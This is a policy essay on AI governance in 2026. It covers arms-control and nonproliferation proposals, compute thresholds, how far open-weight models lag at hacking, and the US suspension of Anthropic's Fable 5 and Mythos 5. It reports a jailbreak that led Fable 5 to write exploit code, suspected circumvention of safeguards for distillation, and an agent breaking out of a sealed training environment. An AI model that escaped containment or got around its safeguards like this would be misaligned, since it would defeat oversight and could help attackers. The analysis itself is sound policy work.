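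Moving a frontier laboratory abroad would be very hard. Ferguson lists advanced chips, electricity, workers who can build data centres, and up to $9 trillion of investment over five years among the constraints on the AI race. A company that left the United States would have to find all of this elsewhere and get its chips past American export controls. Zelikow and colleagues note that six countries dominate the hardware supply chain outside China: the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. A laboratory that settled in one of them would be subject to any rules they agreed on, and one that settled elsewhere could have trouble getting chips. A laboratory that moved would also want to keep its customers, and a government can regulate any model sold on its territory, as the European Union does.

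AI companies also depend on governments more than the comparison with banks suggests. They need land permits, grid connections and protection. Zelikow and colleagues quote researchers at RAND, a policy institute, who found that the strictest level of security they had outlined "does not seem feasible without significant government assistance". A government could offer such help on condition that the company accepts certain duties. This would give the government real leverage, though less than a bank charter does.

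Engineers are the most mobile part of the industry. Ferguson puts the number of elite engineers in the hundreds, and they could change countries much faster than anyone could rebuild a data centre. An unusually harsh law might therefore drive away a country's researchers even if its data centres stayed.

Publishing a model's weights is a more serious threat than moving, because it could take an afternoon. A company that earns most of its money by selling access would be giving away its main product, so the threat is more credible from a company that earns its money in other ways, or from an angry employee. A government can ban publication and punish it, but can't reverse it. Whatever control the US government has over companies at home, it has no such control over laboratories already in China.

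### Three plans for the same danger

Ferguson acknowledges these obstacles but still wants arms control. He describes two races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, and fears that the second could lead to war. China lags in AI and can't make the best chips, most of which TSMC makes in Taiwan, so it might take control of shipping to the island before an American lead became decisive. He proposes a détente in which the United States and China use their joint dominance to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, and a binding agreement among companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

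Ferguson argues that China would be interested in limits because the weaker side has the most to fear. But by his own account, the Soviet Union refused to discuss limits until it had caught up, and China might likewise refuse a deal that fixed it in second place. Timing is a bigger problem. Keeping Mythos-level ability out of most hands is a fixed-capability target, meaning that it permanently restricts one set level of ability. Ferguson cites the estimate that others would reach that level within eighteen months, so negotiators would have to work very fast. Companies could reach their agreement more quickly, but it would probably need a government's approval because antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell.

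In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) start from much the same premise, that AI could greatly amplify a state's power, but reach the opposite conclusion.

Zelikow and colleagues, who include the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, would build defences that don't depend on a rival's consent. They propose three circles of cooperation:

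- A small coalition, starting from the existing work between the United States and Britain, would find out what hostile states could do with the most advanced models and prepare countermeasures.
- A larger group of countries that supply AI hardware would use their control of the supply chain to set conditions. China could join this group if it created an AI safety institute.
- A wider international community would share scientific findings and safety standards.

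They raise the idea, without endorsing it, that suppliers could share the benefits of safe AI systems with countries that agree to regulate AI at home. This resembles the Atoms for Peace programme of 1953, in which countries received help with nuclear power in exchange for forgoing weapons. The nuclear record suggests that countries would want this kind of reward.

The plan's great advantage is that the coalition can begin without China. Its weakness is that the defenders would train models for their "capacity to do terrible harm" to learn how to counter them. This may be necessary, but China could not easily tell such a programme from preparations for an attack, and might respond with a similar programme.

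Koonin rejects a comprehensive treaty but supports narrow agreements on uses that are very dangerous and have few benefits. His candidates are autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, the design of biological or chemical weapons, and attacks on the systems that command nuclear forces. He hopes for something like the Chemical Weapons Convention, which he considers better than nothing even though states have partly violated it.

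These candidates largely avoid the problem of beneficial uses, since attacking a nuclear command system, for example, has no civilian purpose. But some conflict with states' self-interest. Autonomous weapons are the least promising, because armies want them. Dasdan points out that Russia and Ukraine both rapidly expanded their production and use of drones while diplomats discussed how to govern such weapons. Nuclear command is the most promising, since neither superpower gains if the other can't tell whether it is under attack. A treaty on biological weapons would work best by regulating the companies that make DNA to order, as Koonin recommends, because inspectors can at least visit those companies, but could rarely tell from a model alone whether its owner wanted to make medicines or poisons.

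### Offers and refusals in 2026

By late 2026, some of the companies that would be subject to limits were asking for them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination to pace frontier AI development, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better.

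On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out their two principles: limits on how far AI may exceed people can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer should show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. That is the preference of a player in a stag hunt, and, as the game would suggest, they want shared rules so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind.

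They suggest perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7.

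Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that the companies' scores are not comparable because Anthropic divides words into more tokens than OpenAI does. If two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 3, the model that splits it into two tokens has a loss of 1.5 per token, while the model that splits it into three has a loss of 1. A shared limit on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic sooner. The companies could correct this fairly easily by measuring loss per character on the same text.

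Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing his company's loss figures and offering to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One is that loss measures only pre-training, not the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore respect a limit on loss and still build a much more capable system.

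These offers are better evidence of willingness than general statements about risk, because rivals have begun to publish figures they usually keep secret. But nobody has yet agreed to give up anything substantial. Constantin notes that OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI does say that it stopped work on its strongest models for a time in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent broke out of a sealed training environment. That shows a company may stop after a safety incident, but not that it would keep to a limit while a competitor went past it. Brockman's support for a committee that fights AI rules is a reason for caution.

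Ferguson points to an article in the Communist Party journal Qiushi by Chen Yixin, China's head of state security. Chen called for preventing risks from frontier technologies and for special protection of "national strategic assets". Chinese officials, like American ones, can evidently both fear AI and want more of it. The article weakens the claim that Beijing cares only about the AI race, although Chen does not offer to negotiate.

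The American government has the most power over the leading companies and is the least willing to limit them. In March 2026, Ferguson notes, the White House told Congress not to "create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". In May, President Trump put off an order on voluntary testing because, as Ferguson quotes him, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way" of the American lead. He signed a weaker version in June.

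## How a dangerous capability becomes cheap and spreads

Governments that won't limit their own AI laboratories may still want to keep certain AI abilities away from terrorists. Rivals can share that aim, since neither the United States nor China gains anything if a terrorist group learns to design a virus. How long they could keep an ability from terrorists depends on how its cost changes after someone first develops it.

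### The case for nonproliferation

The most detailed plan comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that superpowers can deter one another because each has a lot to lose, but that terrorists and small pariah states are too unpredictable to deter. Governments must therefore limit what such groups can do, as they already try to with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The plan's three pillars are compute security, information security and safeguards.

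Compute security means treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Officers would visit to check that the chips were still there, and owners would have to prove that they had scrapped obsolete ones. Firmware, the built-in code closest to the hardware, could let a chip work out its position from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if it had left the permitted country. Hendrycks and his co-authors justify the focus on chips by citing a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its performance on standard tests.

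Information security protects model weights and research ideas. The plan aims to stop well-resourced terrorist groups and employees who might leak weights out of conviction, but not the best foreign intelligence services, because stopping them could take years and drive away foreign talent. Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. They consider theft by a rival superpower less dangerous than publication, which would give terrorists the weights as well. They therefore propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

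Safeguards are for models that the public can use. Companies would train models to refuse dangerous requests, screen their inputs and outputs, and check the identity of scientists who need help with sensitive work. Governments would test these safeguards. Hendrycks and his co-authors prefer legal liability to licensing here, because good practice changes every year and few agencies have the expertise to keep up.

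Limits on access to chips and model weights and safeguards on hosted models reinforce one another. A terrorist group without chips can't train a model, a group without weights can't run one privately, and a group that turns to a hosted model has to get past its safeguards. The correlation between compute and performance is also a good reason to monitor whoever has the most chips, but it doesn't mean that a given ability will keep needing as much compute as it did at first.

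### Frontier and fixed-capability targets

Helen Toner, a policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, replied in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She agrees that AI could make it much easier to hack infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that enough people would try, and that society isn't ready. But she disagrees that the only answer is to keep such models out of most people's hands indefinitely.

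Her reason is that the best model in the world costs more to train each year, while the cost of matching a given level of performance falls dramatically once somebody has reached it. A policy can therefore have one of two targets. A frontier target applies to whatever models are most advanced, which only a few organisations with enormous clusters can build. A fixed-capability target applies to one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make smallpox in a garage. Building a model with that ability may take a world-class cluster at first, but the number of people who can afford to build one grows every year.

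Toner illustrates this with an imaginary history of the atomic bomb, in which technical advances keep reducing how much uranium a small weapon needs and how enriched it must be. At first governments only have to watch large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspectors intrude on more and more people and catch a smaller share of the bomb-makers. Nuclear technology did not develop like this, but Toner thinks AI is. She writes that something that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

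A policy that makes sense for one target can therefore be useless for the other. Export controls can reduce the number of organizations able to assemble hundreds of thousands of leading chips, but they can't stop someone from assembling eight of them in a basement.

One objection is that the frontier is what matters, because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers with an older one. Toner thinks this defense will work in some cases but should be one part of a wider effort to prepare. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that society could adapt to the danger of humans losing control of an AI system.

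Toner reads Hendrycks and his co-authors as wanting to prevent proliferation indefinitely. But they concede that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution to malicious use" and present it as a way to give policymakers time. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, and Toner herself suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation mean a delay of a year or two. Still, their ban on publishing models with expert-level virology skills applies to a fixed level of capability and has no end date. It would bind a handful of companies when the first such model appeared, and would also bind every competent university laboratory once those laboratories could train one.

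### How a compute threshold erodes

Suppose a dangerous capability first takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a treaty permits training runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP. Training it initially takes 100 times the compute the treaty allows. If better algorithms divide the compute required by *r* every year, a permitted run can produce the capability after log 100 / log *r* years.

Barnett reports published estimates of *r* ranging from 3 to 60. The table shows how long a capability that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP would take to fall to each of three possible ceilings.

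| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Years to reach 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Tenfold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Sixtyfold | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The range is very wide, and the estimates concern general ability, so the cost of a particular skill could fall faster or more slowly. Even at the slowest rate, the treaty's ceiling would become ineffective in a little over four years.

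Governments could keep lowering the compute ceiling, but to keep up with a tenfold yearly improvement they would have to divide it by ten every year. By Parshall's figures, a two-year training run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs 20 H100s. A run of 10²³ FLOP would need only two, so inspectors would be looking for a single office machine. Governments would also have to restrict much more harmless work, because most training below an old ceiling has nothing to do with weapons. Barnett accepts that limits on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

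Better hardware also lowers the cost of training, though it doesn't affect a threshold counted in FLOP. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) assume that each year better algorithms make a unit of compute 2.8 times as effective, close to the bottom of Barnett's range, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute. Together these divide the cost of a fixed capability by 3.9 a year, so a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $420,000 four years later. Over the same period, spending on the largest models would rise more than 150-fold at the growth rate they assume for the leading companies.

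### How far open-weight models lag

Most people who want a capability will wait for somebody to publish a model that has it rather than train their own, so how long they wait depends on how far the best open models lag behind the best closed ones.

In July 2026, AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst could manage to others that need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

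AISI also ran each model ten times on its simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, from the previous November, but DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was behind the frontier even when it was new. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also says it made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

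The open models were cheaper to use. At advertised prices, one long run on the network cost about $85 with either Anthropic model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the least capable model on the network, so these aren't prices for the same result. But on short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

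In the same month, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and some commentators concluded that the lag had vanished. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). A week later, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published very different findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

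The two institutes gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and asked it to turn each into a working attack. It scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2 and 76% for the leading American models. An attacker most wants to be able to run any code on the victim's machine, which the American models achieved with 20 of the 41 flaws on average and Kimi K3 with none. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the attack once in ten attempts. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so members of the public would have got less from them. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights.

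Other assessments were closer to the July estimate. The security company Irregular tests models on a set of long hacking tasks on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 had reached a level closed models first reached in early 2026, but that the best closed models were more reliable over long operations. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the model was about six months behind overall and probably did better on tests than in practice.

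Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete cyberattacks without human help, an ability they had first seen in Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open model for hacking.

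In July AISI warned that open models might not reproduce the jump in ability it had seen in April, but in December it reported that one had done so. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's October model with a tightly restricted Anthropic model from June. The two performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the old ones, though neither completed the hardest. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while the ability available to everyone had risen. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

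Hacking is only one ability. Epoch AI combines many tests into a general index, on which the best open models have been an average of four months behind since January 2026.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking, 2025 | Several | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
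| Epoch AI, general ability, since January 2026 | Best at each date | 4 months on average |
| Barry, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, simulated networks, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 months to its release, 5 to its open weights |

These figures agree fairly well, given how different the tests are. They show the age of the closed models that today's open models have matched, which is slightly different from how long today's closed models will stay ahead. The lag is also measured in time, and when models improve quickly, a few months can mean a very large difference in ability, as Kimi K3's failure on all 41 flaws showed.

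A few months after a model first became able to build complete attacks, doing so was already cheap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out what each fix repaired and built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, using about $1,000 of compute.

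### What distillation explains

Distillation is one reason followers can catch up so cheaply. The follower asks a stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers, often with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This avoids much of the expensive trial and error by which the stronger model learned to solve such problems. The follower still has to pre-train a capable model of its own, and it can copy only what the stronger model's outputs reveal.

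How much of China's progress came about this way is disputed. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, made a more specific accusation before the American security agencies accused six Chinese companies in September 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that he accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable and of having access to Nvidia chips that the United States does not allow China to buy.

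The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's uneven scores support him. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about hacking, so a company that copied Claude's answers would collect many about programming and very few about attacks. Its model would then do well on ordinary tests and badly on exploits, as Kimi K3 did. This evidence is circumstantial, because a company that had put more effort into coding than into hacking would get the same pattern of scores.

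Later results make distillation look less important for hacking. About three months after Kimi K3, Moonshot released a model that matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, although Anthropic restricts access to Mythos and blocks dangerous requests. Moonshot may have gotten around those blocks or copied a different model. But it may also have trained the skill without distillation, since a model that is good at writing and testing software already has many of the skills needed to attack software.

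If Chinese companies depend on distillation, American companies can lengthen the lag by catching fraudulent accounts and showing less of their models' reasoning. These measures will gain little time if the Chinese companies mostly do their own work. Neither government has published evidence of how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation, which would settle how much the companies depend on it.

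### Whether the leaders' advantage shrinks

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT go further than Toner, arguing that the leaders' advantage itself will shrink until "meek" models with small budgets are nearly as good as the best.

Their argument rests on a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss (its error in predicting text) from its training compute *C*. In the version they use, loss = 1.7 + 1070/*C*^0.155, so no amount of compute can bring loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss above that floor, so each increase reduces loss by less than the one before.

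One analysis compares a developer who always spends $1,000 on a model with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. The leader's model has a lower loss, but the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and then shrinks. After ten years the gap is about 0.09, even though the leader is spending roughly $340 million. With an older estimate of the scaling law, the peak comes after about ten years. Changing how fast the leader's spending grows makes little difference in the long run.

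The gap closes faster for people who only want to run a model. Gundlach and his co-authors assume that the price of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year, the slowest of several estimates. They have some evidence that this gap is closing, because cheap commercial models have been catching up with the best ones on an exam-style test called MMLU-Pro. They call their data on training inconclusive, and the gap there may even have been growing.

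The weak point is the assumption that loss captures what matters. Kaplan's objection to limits based on loss applies here too, because the formula leaves out reinforcement learning, and the MIT team says it is unsure whether its results extend to that kind of training. The team also accepts that a tiny difference in loss can mean a large difference in ability, especially in a contest, where each side looks for situations the other can't handle. Hacking is such a contest, and in July 2026 Kimi K3 was far behind the best models at writing exploits even though it was close to them in general rankings.

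Toner's argument holds even if this one is wrong, because a fixed capability can become cheap while the leaders keep pulling ahead. If the MIT team is right, though, rules aimed at the largest models would also lose much of their value, because they would miss small models that were almost as good. The team's paper describes a "governance window" before then, when a few organisations hold a large advantage and rules can be narrow. After that, it suggests, governments would have to monitor far more systems or start regulating data, algorithms and research breakthroughs.

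### The price of enforcement

Rules on algorithms and research would give governments much more power over ordinary people than rules on data centres do. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that strict nonproliferation would require extraordinary state powers. They judge how extraordinary a measure is by how far it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who aren't responsible for those harms, and bypasses normal lawmaking, for example by emergency declaration.

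Kapoor and Narayanan think governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even access to capable hosted ones. Officials would have to license models, with continuing authority over which ones anyone may release, and that authority could soon extend to which research people may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such measures where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for every new model or restrict researchers from moving between countries. If supporters can't name a limit, Kapoor and Narayanan expect the demands to grow with each advance in AI.

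Barnett's plan shows that this worry is reasonable. He wants any limits on research to be narrow, but thinks governments would need some if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. One way to enforce them would be to track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. This is imaginable because few people can currently advance the frontier. It would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

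The American government has tried to restrict software before. It imposed export controls on encryption, proposed that companies include a backdoor for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that Americans have accepted new government powers at other times, as when terrorist attacks with dynamite helped bring about the FBI's surveillance.

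The claim that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to uranium goes too far, because frontier training depends on advanced chips, which governments can control without watching ordinary citizens. But the claim is right about a capability that has already become cheap. Encryption is also an imperfect precedent, because it mainly protects people, whereas a recipe for a pandemic does not. Many people would accept intrusive policing if it reliably prevented an attack that could kill millions, but a permanent ban would become more intrusive and less effective each year.

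A short delay restricts liberty much less. Kapoor and Narayanan regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time, and they call chip export controls modest. Toner supports keeping new frontier models private while open equivalents lag behind. This would lengthen what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time society has to prepare before a new ability becomes widely available. Such a delay applies to the few companies that lead at any moment. When they develop a better model, the restriction applies to that model instead, so nobody has to search private computers for old ones.

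Whether a few months are enough depends on the danger. A software company can repair a flaw in days, but expanding vaccine production may take years, and we can't tell from AISI's figures for hacking how long a lag in biology would last. If defences take much longer than the lag, people will again push for a permanent ban, no matter how badly it would work. Toner admits that she would not like society's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years.

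A delay also works only if whoever is about to publish cooperates. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and put its weights online in November, and no American or British law could have made the company wait.

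## What the law can do to a model on a company's servers

Five months before Moonshot published those weights, the United States had shown how quickly a government can stop people from using a hosted model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two newest models, and by midnight Anthropic had switched both off for everyone. The shutdown is evidence against the claim that law cannot govern AI.

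### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that Anthropic trusted to use it for cyber defence.

At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

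Anthropic had no way to sort its customers by nationality in that time. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that customers did not state their nationality when they signed up, that anyone can disguise their location with commercial software, and that an American could forward a model's answers abroad. Anthropic therefore cut off Americans too, though its older models stayed online.

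Anthropic's technical staff then met officials virtually every day, a person close to the company told Freifeld and Shepardson (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It let approved organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but left the controls on Fable 5 in place. The list of approved organisations had over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1.

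### A letter in place of a rule

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its export bureau, BIS, usually does this through published rules, but it can also tell a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter is private and takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers.

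These letters also need approval from fewer departments than a licence decision does. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to approve the Anthropic letter, according to S&P Global (2026).

Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner in the world, while the earlier ones covered only a few named customers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it. The first is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that Commerce had never used this power before. The second lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. That could justify a ban on customers linked to the Chinese army,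 but it is a strange reason to cut off a legal-software company's staff in Canada. The company, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the court to vacate the order.

The order applied inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. If an American company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign. The rule makes sense when an engineer shows a foreign colleague the design of a missile part, but applying it to an AI model requires deciding what the foreign person has received.

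### What Anthropic might have exported

The model's weights fit the law best. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) calls them "the actual technology item itself". But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect only the company's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that these employees may include some of the people needed to fix a security problem.

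The government had already put weights on the control list in January 2025, when BIS created a classification for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that officials were to presume against granting licences. In May 2025, Commerce announced that it planned to rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, as the law firm Pillsbury explains, but BIS did not remove the classification until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The classification was therefore still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote his letter, though he relied on other powers. Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives May 2025, but neither is quite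 right.

A second possibility is that the export is the model's output. Suppose a model writes working attack software for somebody in Moscow. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use the items they cover, which include some tools for cyberattacks, so Rozenshtein thinks they arguably cover such an answer. The user has also plainly received it. But the letter named the models, not any kind of answer, and Mayer Brown notes that it did not identify any controlled item the models would help someone make. A theory based on dangerous answers would support blocking those answers, but not stopping a foreigner from using Fable 5 for harmless tasks such as translation.

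Anthropic sells remote use of its models, which is the hardest case to fit under export law. A customer sends a question and gets a reply without seeing the weights or source code. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown found all three still on the bureau's website. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS has also distinguished the release of a technology from merely potential access to it.

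Commerce could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled person can work out some of the source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover it. Reconstructing source code is slow and difficult, however, while distillation is common practice, which weakens the comparison. But distillation takes an enormous number of questions, and a government could act against campaigns that large without treating each foreigner's question as an export.

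Congress has considered giving Commerce clearer authority. On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled items that could pose a serious risk to national security, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The senators who introduced a companion bill acknowledged that current law does not explicitly address remote access, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025). By June the House bill was still in a Senate committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview*. Legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt, so the bill doesn't prove that Commerce lacked the power. But the bill might not cover a chatbot even if it passed, because its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticises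 the Senate version for defining cloud services too narrowly.

Another law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, already supports sanctions that bar companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. But it forbids controls on "informational materials", and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, it is an even weaker basis for the order.

Commerce therefore had a good legal argument about the weights, but Anthropic wasn't sending those to its customers. It was selling them a service, and Commerce's legal argument about that was poor. Anthropic still complied that night, after Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and it negotiated instead of going to court. HSF Kramer suggests negotiation may bring faster and better results than a lawsuit in such cases. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to avoid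 a long fight with the government. A company with less to lose might have sued, and might well have won.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

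Rozenshtein relays the administration's account, which came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI. Sacks said the technique made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In his account, the export controls were a reluctant last resort. Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern.

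Anthropic answered that the jailbreak exposed nothing unusual. When it gave other models the same work, it found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company also said that testers had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards without finding a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the security specialist Alex Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks.

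On the public evidence, the jailbreak was minor. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, with billions of dollars at stake, but it named the models, so outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat the test. The government published no evidence of its own. Kessler told Congress that the decision was based on an official evaluation of the risks, and that assessing models was the job of CAISI, the testing centre at Commerce. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the safeguards in place at launch and the improved ones, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

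Whether a minor jailbreak should matter depends on the purpose of the controls. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two approaches. Under an incremental-risk approach, a government restricts a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already do. Under a capability-based approach, it restricts any model with a sensitive ability, regardless of what else is available. Anthropic's comparison is relevant only under the incremental-risk approach, where it is a strong defence.

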